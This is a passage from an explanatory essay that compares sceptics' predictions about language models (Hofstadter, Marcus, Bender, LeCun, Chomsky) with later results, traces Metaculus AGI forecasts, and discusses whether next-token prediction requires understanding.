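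Another task was to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail stably. GPT-4 suggested laying the eggs on the book in three rows of three to support the laptop, whereas ChatGPT proposed balancing the eggs on the nail. Both answers were in good English, so the comparison helps separate fluency from ability, although one puzzle can't show how often GPT-4 would give the better answer.

The programming test came closer to an ordinary experiment. The researchers used 100 problems that the practice website LeetCode had published after the end of GPT-4's main training. GPT-4 solved about 38% at the first attempt, roughly the same as the site's human users and twice as many as one of the GPT-3.5 models. On other programming problems, memorisation inflated GPT-4's scores. Mitchell recounts in The Yale Review that it did exceptionally well on problems from before its training cutoff but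 much worse on newer ones. The LeetCode test suggests that a good deal of its ability was nevertheless real.

The researchers also published clear failures. When they asked GPT-4 how many prime numbers there are between 150 and 250, it answered 13, but when they asked it to list them, it listed 18. It often got short sums wrong if it had to answer immediately. They thought one cause was that the model writes one token at a time and can't go back, which makes it hard to plan. It also couldn't learn from experience after training, so it lacked an important part of intelligence by their own definition.

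Critics objected mainly to the method. The researchers acknowledged that their approach was informal and subjective and might not meet the standards of scientific evaluation. Maarten Sap, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told *The New York Times* that the paper was an example of companies using the format of research for publicity. Microsoft, which employed the researchers, had invested heavily in OpenAI and stood to gain from a favourable verdict. Gary Marcus argued that without access to the training data, nobody outside OpenAI could tell which tasks were new. Even the unicorn may have been less unusual than it looked, since the web contains many TikZ drawings, including some of animals.

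Outside researchers couldn't repeat the tests exactly, because OpenAI never released the version that Microsoft had used. Bubeck later said in a talk that GPT-4's drawings of unicorns got worse as OpenAI trained it further for safety. Anyone who got a poor drawing from the released model could not tell whether the paper's claims were exaggerated or the model had changed.

The criticism is strong where the paper gives a single impressive example, because readers can easily mistake it for a general ability, as Hofstadter's readers mistook a list of labels for physics. It is weaker for the LeetCode result, which gives a score on a sample of problems and compares it with human performance. The paper gave good evidence that GPT-4 could do more than talk. Whether that amounted to early AGI depended on how much weight a reader gave to the abilities GPT-4 lacked.

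### When the Metaculus forecasts moved

Metaculus forecasts are more useful than recollections for judging ChatGPT's influence because they have dates. The table shows the median forecast for "weakly general AI", the easier of the site's two main AGI questions.

| Date of forecast | Median date for weakly general AI | Time remaining |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | 2032 | 12 years |
| October 2021 | 2047 | 26 years |
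| Mid-April 2022 | 2033 | 11 years |
| 24 March 2023 | 2025 | A little over 2 years |
| June 2025 | February 2027 | Under 2 years |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | Under 2 years |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | A little over 2 years |

The figures for 2020 and 2021 come from a comment by Greg Colbourn on *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022). He suggested that the forecast had drifted later because GPT-4 had not appeared. In about a week of April 2022, before ChatGPT existed, the median dropped from the 2040s to 2033. Between October 2021 and March 2023, the forecast came forward by about 22 years. About 14 years of that shift happened before anybody outside OpenAI could have talked to ChatGPT, so ChatGPT and GPT-4 together can account for at most eight.

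Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022) connects the April drop with three results. DALL-E 2 made pictures from descriptions. PaLM explained jokes and solved 58% of a set of school mathematics problems, close to the average for children aged nine to twelve. DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, outperformed the company's earlier Gopher, with 280 billion, after training on much more text with about the same amount of computing power. Developers had been making their models too big for the amount of text they used, and could now expect better results from future models for the same money.

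Google hadn't opened PaLM to the public, so most forecasters could only read about it. They may have read too much into the examples Google selected, but chatting with it can't have persuaded them.

Some of the drop may have had nothing to do with the technology. A post on Astral Codex Ten described its size as puzzling, since four or five equally exciting things had happened in the previous decade. The post suggested that forecasters might be copying one another's alarm, because many Metaculus users also read LessWrong, a forum where Eliezer Yudkowsky had just published a very gloomy essay about AI. The number of forecasters on the question had also risen from 284 to 354 in a month. If the newcomers expected AGI sooner, the median could have fallen without any of the earlier forecasters changing their minds.

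In May 2022 DeepMind announced Gato, a single network that could play video games, control a robot arm and hold a simple conversation. One forecaster then moved their forecast from 2034 to 2026, explaining that the main doubt had been whether anybody would bother to combine language and games in one system, as the question required. Gato held conversations poorly by later standards, so fluency probably did not cause the change.

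Two years earlier, Metaculus (2020) had opened a separate question on what date the site's top forecasters would give for the first AGI as of 1 July 2022. It resolved as June 2030, so five months before ChatGPT these forecasters already expected AGI within eight years. However, they were a selected group, and their date isn't directly comparable with the medians in the table.

Leong (2023) recorded Metaculus's forecasts in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, ten days after GPT-4 came out, and wondered whether this was the "fire alarm" for AGI. GPT-4 had given forecasters reasons specific to the weak AGI question. Its SAT mathematics score was above the required 75th percentile, and it scored 87.5% on a harder variant of the Winograd schemas, where the question requires 90% on the original kind. Two of the four conditions therefore looked nearly met. One commenter on LessWrong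 pointed out that the forecast date had started moving closer around December 2021, before any of the obvious milestones, and had fallen steeply ever since. Another extrapolated the decline, at 16 years of forecast per calendar year, and got an arrival date for AGI of 31 October 2023.

In March 2023, the median forecast for weakly general AI was a little over two years away. By August 2025 it was April 2027, and by July 2026 it had moved to August 2028, still a little over two years away. The median for the harder question moved earlier, from July 2033 in June 2025 to October 2032 in July 2026. If forecasters had simply become less confident in AI progress, both dates should have moved later. The date for weakly general AI may be moving later because few developers have a reason to build a system that can pass for human.

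## The sceptics' test questions and what became of them

Between 2020 and 2023, several well-known sceptics published questions that they thought language models could not answer, or never would. They usually printed the exact wording, so anybody can put the same questions to a later model. That is a fairly direct test of whether the sceptics underrated fluent models, although a model can answer a question correctly and still have the weakness the question was meant to expose.

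### Hofstadter's nonsense questions

In June 2022 *The Economist* published *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, in which Hofstadter described how he and a colleague, David Bender, had tested GPT-3 with nonsensical questions. When they asked when Egypt had been transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, it answered 13 October 2017. It also said that fried eggs typically eat toast and fruit for breakfast, and that a grain of salt would break the Andromeda galaxy into an infinite number of parts.

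Hofstadter called these answers "cluelessly clueless", because GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea what it was talking about. He concluded that it had no concepts, only an enormous amount of absorbed text. He thought most people missed this because they asked easy questions whose answers were already in public text, and then believed the model was thinking. This is the ELIZA effect as he defined it in 1995.

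A LessWrong user called rictic replied with a short prompt, which Willison (2022) reproduced in *GPT-3 prompt for spotting nonsense questions*. The prompt instructed GPT-3 to answer questions about real events and to reply "yo be real" to nonsense questions. With this prompt, GPT-3 often rejected nonsense.

Two years earlier, in 2020, Kevin Lacker had noticed that GPT-3 would answer nonsense questions (it said the sun has one eye), and Nick Cammarata of OpenAI had found that a similar instruction fixed the problem. *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* then tested the idea on 51 questions, using a prompt that included examples of both sensible and nonsense questions. GPT-3 correctly identified 14 of the 15 nonsense questions and 29 of the 36 sensible ones. In response to the other nonsense question, it explained how to calculate the volume of a square.

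GPT-3's mistakes about sensible questions suggest that it relied partly on superficial cues. One of the nonsense examples in the prompt mentioned rainbows and Hawaii, and GPT-3 then dismissed the sensible question of why Hawaii has so many rainbows. It also dismissed half of the questions that made sense but nobody could reasonably answer, such as what Larry Page's Gmail password is.

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, suspected that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones rather than sense from nonsense. Davis (2022) therefore allowed a third answer, "I don't know", and wrote roughly two dozen new questions. GPT-3 correctly rejected a question about the name of the prophet Amos's pet lobster and correctly answered "I don't know" when asked for his mother's name. But it also rejected the sensible question of whether there are as many muses as planets,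 and answered "I don't know" when asked whether someone can put a tomato on top of their driver's license. Davis concluded that GPT-3 did better than chance but was not reliable.

### What a model does by default and what it can do

In most written lists of questions and answers, the questions make sense and each one is answered. A model that continues text is therefore most likely to give a confident answer, even when the question is absurd. Telling the model that a question may be nonsense changes which continuation is likely. Hofstadter had shown GPT-3's default behaviour, and the replies showed that it could do better with such an instruction.

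*Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* points out that a good answer can prove that the model knows how to do something, while a bad answer may only mean that it needed a different prompt.

But the instruction also made the task easier. Suppose that only one question in 10,000 is nonsense. To be 80% sure that a particular question is nonsense, a reader needs its wording to be about 40,000 times as likely in a nonsense question as in a sensible one. If the reader knows that a third of the questions are nonsense, the wording has to be only eight times as likely. Finding "President Obama" and "prime number" in the same sentence might be enough. GPT-3 could therefore have done well with the instruction by detecting odd combinations of words, without much understanding of what presidents or numbers are.

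Users found that ChatGPT handled Hofstadter's questions without special instruction, which made it a better test. The failure could therefore be fixed in systems that learn from text, although OpenAI had fine-tuned ChatGPT to challenge false premises, so the new behaviour doesn't prove that its underlying model had better concepts.

Hofstadter was right to warn ordinary users, who got GPT-3's default behaviour and had no reason to add an instruction about nonsense. But what GPT-3 could do with help matters more for forecasting what language models might become, since developers can turn that into the default. Sejnowski's view that GPT-3 had mirrored its interviewers in the session also concerns the prompt more than the model's limits.

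### Hofstadter's reversal

*Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* excerpts a podcast interview that Hofstadter gave a year after the *Economist* essay. In it, he said he now thought AI might very soon become far more intelligent than people, and that this terrified and depressed him. Part of him thought it would take five years, part thought 20, and part had no idea.

His main reason was that his expectations had repeatedly proved wrong. He had started to study the mind around 1960, when a single typing error could ruin a computer program, and had thought it would take hundreds of years to make such rigid machines behave as flexibly as a mind. Then programs beat the best players at chess and Go, and others learned to translate, answer difficult questions and write poetry. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he had guessed that any program able to beat everybody at chess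 would have general intelligence and might prefer to talk about poetry, but Deep Blue could only play chess.

He was also surprised that LLMs are feed-forward, meaning that signals pass through the network in one direction. His theory of the self depends on loops, and he had never imagined that deep thinking could come from a network without them. He may have conceded slightly too much, because each token an LLM produces feeds into its choice of the next. This is a kind of loop, somewhat like thinking by writing notes and reading them back.

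Fluency contributed to this change of mind. Hofstadter said that with ChatGPT and GPT-4 it felt as if something merited the word "I", which he had never felt about a pharmacy's telephone robot. But chess and Go don't involve conversation, and he had been expressing similar fears in private since at least 2014, long before fluent chatbots. He was forecasting what the systems would become, and said that they still made too many mistakes for anyone to call them more intelligent than people.

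Only days later, Hofstadter published an essay in *The Atlantic* that sounds very different. A reader had sent him a text in which GPT-4, writing as Hofstadter, explained why he had written *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. *Hofstadter on LLMs* (Mill, 2023) quotes him describing such models as "repellent and threatening to humanity". *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the "nature of truth"* (The Decoder, 2023) adds that he called the text a travesty and was baffled that intelligent friends let opaque systems do their intellectual work. He thought it a deep mistake to treat a program that had never experienced anything outside text as a reliable authority on the world.

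The interview and the essay are compatible, because someone can believe both that machines will soon surpass people and that nobody should trust GPT-4's account of an author's life. Hofstadter was well placed to judge GPT-4's text because he knew why he had written the book. He no longer believed that human-level AI was remote, but he still thought that readers trusted fluent text too easily.

### Marcus and Davis's everyday problems

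In January 2020, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published a list of simple prompts that GPT-2 had failed. That August, he and Ernest Davis published a similar article about GPT-3 in *MIT Technology Review*. In one problem, somebody with a cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, can't smell anything, and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a dining table is too wide for the doorway, and GPT-3 proposed cutting the door in half with a table saw. Marcus and Davis concluded that the model was "a fluent spouter of bullshit" and not a reliable interpreter of the world. They also doubted that it was an important step towards AGI, although its fluency made many people feel that it might be.

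They did not claim that the failures were typical. They had designed the problems to be hard and first tried them on a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, dropping the ones it answered well. OpenAI had not given them access to GPT-3, so they had to use someone else's account and could test only about 150 prompts.

In June 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, tried some of the old problems on a newer version of GPT-3. By his count in *My Bet*, the newer model got five to seven of nine that GPT-2 had failed, and four and a half of six that the original GPT-3 had failed. It now suggested removing the legs of the table. Alexander described a cycle in which Marcus finds tasks that supposedly require true intelligence, a bigger model does them a year or two later, and critics find slightly harder ones. He had also bet a reader that image generators would overcome similar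 mistakes within three years, and in 2025 he reported winning.

Marcus, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, accepted that many of the examples no longer made the models fail, but saw "zero qualitative change". He agreed that any particular question was now more likely to get a correct answer, but argued that the models still had no internal model of the world and that anyone who tried could still make them fail. Davis had just done so by asking GPT-3 when Sally's cow, which died yesterday, would be alive again, and telling it to think step by step. GPT-3 answered nine months, after allowing a few hours for the burial and nine months for the birth of a new cow.

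Davis also pointed out that Alexander had tested only questions the old model got wrong, so he could see improvements but not new mistakes. When Davis reran all the questions from the *Technology Review* article, fewer answers were absurd and some were now correct, but others had got worse. The overall gain was much smaller than Alexander's six questions suggested.

*GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reports that GPT-4 correctly answered all 15 problems in Alexander's post. These too were questions that older models had failed, so the test could not show whether GPT-4 had become worse at questions they had answered correctly. But luck is unlikely to explain the perfect score, since a model with an even chance on each question would get all 15 right about once in 33,000 attempts.

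Marcus had offered Alexander a bet that, given unrestricted access to GPT-4, he and Davis would find many failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, Alexander declined because he expected the same, but he disagreed about what the failures meant. GPT-3 had roughly 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2 and did better, so he saw no reason to think that progress would stop before human level. He also put the questions to a five-year-old girl, who scored 73% to GPT-3's 63%, and asked whether she had a model of the world. One child isn't much of a sample, and similar scores can come from different kinds of mistake, but the comparison is a fair reply to the argument that a silly answer proves a mind has no model of the world.

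In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus objected that Alexander had wrongly attributed the word "prove" to him. Alexander's post now says that Marcus took the failures as evidence, which is fairer. Still, the evidence was weaker than Marcus thought, because a mistake shows that a particular model is unreliable but not whether a larger model of the same kind will repeat it.

A commenter on the GPT-4 post defended finding new problems. Nobody has an exact description of human intelligence, the commenter argued, so it is reasonable to keep saying that AGI has not arrived if each new model lacks some important human ability. Another replied that if some class of problems will always be hard for language models, somebody should be able to build a test that successive models keep failing. Both points seem right. New failures can support the claim that AGI has not arrived yet, but to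 claim that language models will never reach it requires a kind of failure that persists as models improve.

### Whether developers patched the answers

Test questions lose some of their value once they are published. Someone might write correct answers for the model to learn, or the questions might get into the training text along with explanations of what went wrong. For example, Marcus and Davis wrote in their article that the sensible thing to do with the table was to turn it on its side or take off its legs.

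The economist Gary Smith thought that OpenAI was correcting GPT-3's answers by hand. In January 2022 he asked GPT-3 four times whether it was safe to walk downstairs backwards with his eyes closed, and got contradictory answers, one of which was a question about whether he had a TV. On 18 March he asked twice more and got the same sensible warning each time. Some other answers changed overnight. For example, GPT-3 gave a noncommittal answer on 18 March when asked whether a quarterback should lie down before throwing a football, but on 19 March the answer was no. Smith knew that OpenAI had hired about 40 contractors to help train the model, and he inferred that they were making the corrections.

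He later withdrew the claim. The contractors had produced examples and ratings for fine-tuning, and OpenAI said it did not employ anyone to edit the model's answers. Both kinds of change had better explanations. OpenAI had released new models between January and March, which could account for the general improvement. GPT-3 also chose its words partly at random, so the same question could get different answers on consecutive days. When another user repeatedly asked one of Smith's questions, whether to start a campfire with a match or a bat, most of the answers recommended a match, but one said either would do.

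Smith's evidence therefore doesn't show patching, but it doesn't rule out other contamination, since OpenAI kept its training data secret. Most of the training text for the first versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4 came from before October 2021. Hofstadter's questions were published in June 2022, so that text is unlikely to include them, though later fine-tuning could have. Marcus and Davis's problems date from 2020, so the original training text could have included them.

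Asking new versions of a question is a better check. Alexander tried a similar problem alongside each of Marcus's and found no sign that OpenAI had added the originals by hand. One reader of the GPT-4 post reworded a couple of the problems and got equally good answers. These checks were informal, but their results are hard to explain if the models had only memorised particular answers.

More systematic tests had mixed results. In 2024 researchers at Scale AI wrote over 1,000 new school mathematics problems to match a popular benchmark. Some models did noticeably worse on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones, but the leading models did about as well on both. In the summer of 2023 Davis and Scott Aaronson tested GPT-4, equipped with software for calculation, on 105 original problems in science and mathematics. It solved many and failed at many others,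 so Marcus would probably have won his bet.

Familiar text can also make a model do worse. In 2024 users found that chatbots sometimes answered a trivial problem as if it were a famous riddle. When asked how a man with one goat can cross a river in a boat that holds both, for example, a chatbot might send him back and forth for no reason, as if the problem were the riddle about a wolf, a goat and a cabbage. Judging such a model by the original riddle would overrate it, but judging it by the altered version would probably underrate it, since the model could often solve problems of similar difficulty that did not resemble a well-known one.

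### The octopus and the bear

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it learns which messages tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

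Bender and Koller thought the octopus could manage small talk. If A described a catapult she had built for throwing coconuts, the octopus could answer with something like "Cool idea, great job!", and A would supply the meaning herself. Then a bear attacks A, and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus has no idea what bears or sticks are, so it can't help. In an appendix, Bender and Koller gave A's plea for help to GPT-2, which produced nothing useful. They also showed that it couldn't reliably complete "Three plus five equals".

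Later models handled both prompts easily. The writer Gwern Branwen got some sensible continuations from GPT-3 within weeks, and any current chatbot can offer advice about bears. The comparison is open to objection because the octopus had read only the messages of two islanders who had never mentioned a bear, whereas an LLM is trained on accounts of bear attacks and instructions for making spears. But for the same reason, the example was a poor guide to what text can teach. Text describes much of the world, and a system that learns from enough of it can often give useful answers about things it has never encountered.

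Bender and Koller's main claim doesn't depend on the bear example. They define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression in a language and i is what a speaker intends to communicate by it, usually about something outside language. Understanding means getting from e to i. Text contains only the expressions, so they argue that a system trained only on text can't learn the pairs. Bender restated this in 2023 with another thought experiment. A person who knows no Thai is shut in the National Library of Thailand, without any of the books that contain pictures or foreign words. Given enough time, the person might learn to produce convincing Thai, but Bender maintains that they would never learn what any of it meant.

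A good answer about bears can't refute this argument, because Bender can reply that the reader supplied the meaning. That reply would be consistent, but it also means we can't use the argument to predict which questions a language model will get wrong. Bender and Koller also predicted that the octopus couldn't help A, and for language models that prediction failed.

### The object on the moved table

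Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave a more precise example on Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022. Everyone knows that if you push a table, an object on it will move with it. He believed that no text explained this, and that a machine that learned only from text would therefore never learn it, even one as powerful as "GPT-5000".

ChatGPT could answer this question by the end of that year, and GPT-4 could also explain the role of friction. LeCun had probably overlooked how much text describes the same fact indirectly. Stories mention cups sliding off trays, and physics books explain why someone can pull a tablecloth out from under the plates. A model could combine such descriptions without having read his exact example.

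LeCun then turned to harder problems. In March 2023, after GPT-4 had solved a puzzle about a row of gears, he suggested that it might have trained on the puzzle and proposed a new one. Seven gears are arranged in a circle, each meshing with its neighbours, and the question is which way one gear turns if another turns clockwise. None of them can move, because neighbouring gears have to turn in opposite directions, which is impossible with an odd number in a ring. One user reported that GPT-4 solved the puzzle after he told it to think carefully because the question came from Yann LeCun, who was very dubious about AIs like it. Here too, the default answer would have been a poor guide to the model's ability.

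He has since put more weight on the amount of information in text. In 2024 he estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the optic nerve carries about 20 million bytes a second, so the child has taken in roughly 10^15 bytes. The text used to train a large model came to about 2 × 10^13 bytes, some 50 times less. The comparison is a reason to think that children have a rich source of knowledge that LLMs lack, but it doesn't show how much of it children need, since blind children also learn that an object on a table moves when the table does.

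### Chomsky's sentence and the impossible languages

The linguist Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull published "The False Promise of ChatGPT" in *The New York Times* in March 2023. Their example was the sentence "John is too stubborn to talk to", which means that nobody can reason with John. They wrote that ChatGPT might well take it to mean that John is too stubborn to talk to other people, by analogy with "John ate", which means that John ate something. The essay reprinted a long conversation with ChatGPT about the ethics of transforming Mars, but included no answer from it about this sentence. Readers who asked ChatGPT about the sentence quickly posted correct explanations, and this example failed sooner than any of the sceptics' others.

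Chomsky and his colleagues also claimed in the essay that such programs can learn languages impossible for humans as easily as possible ones, and so reveal nothing about human language. This claim was easier to test properly. In 2024 Julie Kallini and colleagues trained small models of the GPT-2 type on ordinary English and on altered versions of it. In some versions they shuffled the words. In another, they put the marker that shows whether a verb is singular or plural a fixed number of words after the verb. No known human language uses this kind of counting rule. The models learned ordinary English more efficiently than the altered versions. The linguist Tim Hunter objected that the counting experiment did not properly compare rules based on word position with rules based on grammatical structure. Even so, it now looks doubtful that the models learn both kinds of language equally well.

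Chomsky had a stroke in June 2023 and has not answered these results. The essay's broadest claim was that language models can describe and predict but can't explain, for instance, why an apple falls. ChatGPT would readily explain the fall by gravity. Chomsky could have replied that it was repeating other people's explanations, and its answer to such a familiar question can't show whether that is true.

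### Predictions about behaviour and claims about meaning

Much of the disagreement over whether events have refuted the sceptics comes from treating the prediction that a model will get a question wrong in the same way as the claim that it doesn't mean anything by its answer. Asking the model the question can disprove the prediction, but the claim may be compatible with any answer.

| Statement | Could a model's answers refute it? | Result |
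|---|---|---|
| Hofstadter: GPT-3 can't tell that a question is nonsense | Yes | Partly wrong about GPT-3, and wrong about its successors |
| Marcus and Davis: GPT-3's successors will still make confident mistakes | Yes | Right |
| Marcus: bigger models bring no qualitative change | Only if he says what would count as one | Disputed |
| Bender and Koller: the octopus can't help with the bear | Yes, if it stands for a language model | Wrong |
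| Bender and Koller: text alone can't teach meaning | No | A dispute about what meaning is |
| LeCun: a text-only model will never learn that the object moves with the table | Yes | Wrong |
| Chomsky and colleagues: ChatGPT may misread the sentence about John | Yes | Wrong within days |
| Chomsky and colleagues: models learn impossible languages just as easily | Yes, by training them | Doubtful |

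The sceptics' best prediction was that fluent models would go on making mistakes with complete confidence. In December 2022 Marcus predicted that GPT-4 would still make things up and reason unreliably about the physical world, and it did. In June 2023 a judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had answered that it was. The 2026 study of confidence calibration found that newer models still express more certainty than their accuracy justifies.

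Marcus also predicted that developers would not be able to connect GPT-4's output reliably to other software. This prediction has proved much less accurate, since companies now sell chatbots that search databases and run programs, although he could fairly say that these chatbots are not fully reliable.

Marcus and Davis were right that GPT-3 was unreliable, and users had good reason to listen to them. But a model that makes confident mistakes can still be a step towards AGI. Several sceptics treated one model's mistake as a limit on all models, and people who relied on their examples in 2020 or 2022 would have expected much slower progress than occurred.

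The examples are not a fair sample of sceptical opinion, because people remember and repeat the ones that failed. They also don't show that the enthusiasts had good reasons for expecting progress. Someone impressed by GPT-3's prose and someone who had studied how models improved with size might both have expected it, but only the second had much evidence.

### Marcus and LeCun in 2026

Neither man has accepted that language models are enough for AGI. Marcus, who signed one of the 2026 replies in *Nature*, now says his main claim in 2022 was that more training data alone would not fix language models' false statements or faulty reasoning. He has long argued for systems that combine neural networks with explicit rules and symbols, and he regards chatbots that run code as a step in that direction.

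Alexander's 2022 forecasts show how much room there is between the two positions. He gave a 90% chance that AGI would descend in some important way from the kind of deep learning behind GPT-3, but only a 40% chance that it would do so without another major change of method. He also gave a 66% chance that by 2030 a language model would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning. If AGI comes from a language model with substantial additions, both men could claim to have been right.

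Marcus has also made a bet with clearer terms. At the end of 2024 he and Miles Brundage, who had left OpenAI, agreed on ten tasks, including following the plot of a new film, writing a long program without bugs, and making a discovery worthy of a Nobel prize. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. If not, Brundage will give $20,000.

LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded a company to build what he calls world models, systems that learn largely from video and other sensory data to predict the consequences of actions. He still thinks language models alone will not reach human-level intelligence. His prediction about the table was wrong, but the company is based on the broader idea behind it, that observation is a better way than reading for a machine to learn how the physical world works.

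## Whether predicting text well requires understanding

LLMs learn most of what they know by predicting the next token, and people disagree about whether a program could become very good at this without modelling what the text is about. In a 2022 essay quoted in The Yale Review, Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that a system trained only on language would never approximate human intelligence, even if it trained until the heat death of the universe. Others think the task of predicting text itself pushes a model towards understanding.

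### How training scores a prediction

Given some text, an LLM assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. After "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", for example, it should give "deserved" a high probability and "grapes" a very low one. A separate training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the network to make that token more probable. The number it tries to reduce is called the loss. It is the average, over all the tokens in the training text, of

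−log₂ p(next token given the preceding text)

The loss is measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2. The loss on a token is zero if the model gave that token a probability of 100%, 1 bit if the probability was 50%, and 10 bits if it was about 0.1%.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, explain that this loss is also the average number of bits per token that an ideal encoder would need if it used the model's predictions to give likely tokens short codes. A model that predicts text better can therefore compress it into less space. Some researchers have long believed that compressing well and being intelligent are closely connected. For example, someone who knew the laws of motion could replace a long table of the planets' positions with a few starting figures and a formula.

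### Sutskever's detective novel

OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever applied this idea to language in a 2023 talk with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia. *Can LLMs Reason by Predicting the Next Word?* quotes his example of a detective novel with a complicated plot and many characters and clues. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone together to identify the murderer, and the next word is the murderer's name. Sutskever said that to predict that word, a model has to work out who did it from the characters' strengths, weaknesses and intentions, which takes "a fair amount of reasoning". In another interview that year, he said that a network trained this way is "learning a world model".

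He is surely right that a model that could name the culprit in one new novel after another would need to do something equivalent to following the plot. But a model can get better at predicting the name without doing that. If there are eight suspects and the model treats them as equally likely, its loss on the name is 3 bits. If it has learned from other novels that the murderer is rarely one of the four people whom the police suspect first, it can mostly rule them out and reduce its loss to about 2 bits without following a single clue. If its training text included reviews that gave away the ending, its loss may be close to zero. A lower loss on the murderer's name is therefore evidence of reasoning only if the model had no easier way to achieve it.

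Good prediction doesn't always require the truth either, since people write plenty of false or one-sided things. *On form versus meaning* (Aaronson, 2022) contains a short essay arguing that an AI system trained on form can never learn meaning. GPT-3 had written the essay on request, though some readers at first thought Aaronson had. When a reader asked for an essay proving the opposite, GPT-3 wrote one just as confidently. One commenter objected that the training text must have contained a great deal on the subject. If so, GPT-3 could write either essay by following common arguments, regardless of what it understood about meaning.

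Aaronson was nevertheless impressed. GPT-3 could answer whether Mount Everest or a shoebox is bigger, a question that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had failed to answer when he asked it in 2014. He thought GPT-3 had no explicit model of the world outside text, and that it had shown "how astonishingly far one can get without such a model". Sutskever would say that GPT-3 got that far because it had started to learn such a model.

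### What one correct inference is worth

A small example shows how strongly the training task rewards understanding. Suppose the training text contains this:

"The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too large. What is too large? The ..."

Grammar allows "trophy" and "suitcase" equally. A model that guesses between them gives each a probability of 50%, so its loss is −log₂ 0.5, or 1 bit. A model that gives the correct word, "trophy", 95% has a loss of −log₂ 0.95, or about 0.07 bits. Working out what "it" refers to therefore reduces the loss by 0.93 bits, which is nearly all of the loss on that token. But few tokens depend on this kind of inference. If one in 1,000 does, the average reduction is about 0.0009 bits per token.

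Grammar affects far more of the text. Suppose that at one token in five, a model that hadn't learned English grammar would give half its probability to words that can't come next. Learning grammar would save it 1 bit at each of those tokens.

| What the model learns | Share of tokens affected | Bits saved on each | Average saving per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 1 in 5 | 1 | 0.2 bits |
| What "it" refers to | 1 in 1,000 | 0.93 | 0.0009 bits |

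The shares are invented, but with other plausible figures a model would still reduce its loss much more at first by learning grammar than by learning to reason. This suggests why a model may become fluent long before it reasons reliably.

The history of language models fits this order. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) compares how successive models continued the words "The meaning of life is". A network from the mid-2010s produced ungrammatical nonsense about "the tradition of the ancient human reproduction". GPT-2 (2019) wrote grammatical sentences that made little sense together, and GPT-3 and GPT-4 wrote grammatical, coherent passages.

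Even a saving of 0.0009 bits reduces a model's loss, and once the model has learned grammar, it can reduce its loss further only by learning other things, including facts and inferences. A larger network trained on more text can therefore keep improving at them. But a model that always guessed in cases like the trophy would have almost the same average loss as one that nearly always got them right, though a user would notice the difference at once. Instead of relying on average loss alone, developers can train a model further on problems that require reasoning and reward it for correct answers, as they have done with the so-called reasoning models since 2024.

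### Prediction in worlds small enough to check

Nobody can list everything an LLM would need to represent to predict ordinary text, so researchers have trained small models on sequences from simpler worlds, where they know exactly what a correct internal model would contain.

Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or any description of the board. It learned to predict legal moves, and the researchers could read the position of the pieces from its internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the predicted moves changed to match. Training the network only to predict moves had produced a model of the board, which the network used to make its predictions.

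In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues got a less encouraging result with a network trained on directions for taxi journeys in New York. The network almost always predicted a legal next turn. But the street map they reconstructed from its predictions included streets that don't exist, some of which would have needed flyovers above real ones. Closing about 1% of the streets reduced the network's accuracy from nearly 100% to about two thirds. The network had learned to predict ordinary journeys extremely well without an accurate map.

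Neither network learned from ordinary language, so these experiments don't establish what GPT-4 or its successors represent. But Li's network shows that learning to predict symbols can produce a working model of what the symbols describe. Excellent predictions don't guarantee a sound model, though, because Vafa's network predicted well and still failed when the streets changed, which is when an accurate map would have been most useful.

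### Whether better predictors do better on tests

If Sutskever is right, models that predict text better should also do better on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Huang and colleagues checked this with 31 publicly available LLMs and 12 benchmarks of general knowledge and common sense, programming, and mathematics. They measured prediction in bits per character because models divide text into tokens differently. They used web pages, code and mathematical papers from June to October 2023 so that the models were unlikely to have been trained on the text.

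The correlation between average score and bits per character was −0.93, where −1 would mean that scores rose in a perfectly straight line as bits per character fell. Scores typically differed from a straight line by about three percentage points. The general-purpose models all had at least four times as many parameters as GPT-2, which could already write grammatical English, so the differences in their scores probably have little to do with grammar. Better prediction therefore seems to have gone together with abilities beyond fluency.

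The relationship depended on the kind of text. Scores in mathematics were much more closely related to how well a model predicted mathematical papers than to how well it predicted ordinary web pages. This makes sense if a model learns mathematics mainly from text that can't be predicted well without knowing mathematics. Alibaba's Qwen models scored above the line in mathematics. The researchers found signs that these models had been trained on some of the test questions, so they left them out of the mathematics calculation. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) questions whether the straight line holds for programming, since code follows strict formal rules and earlier work had treated it as just another kind of language.

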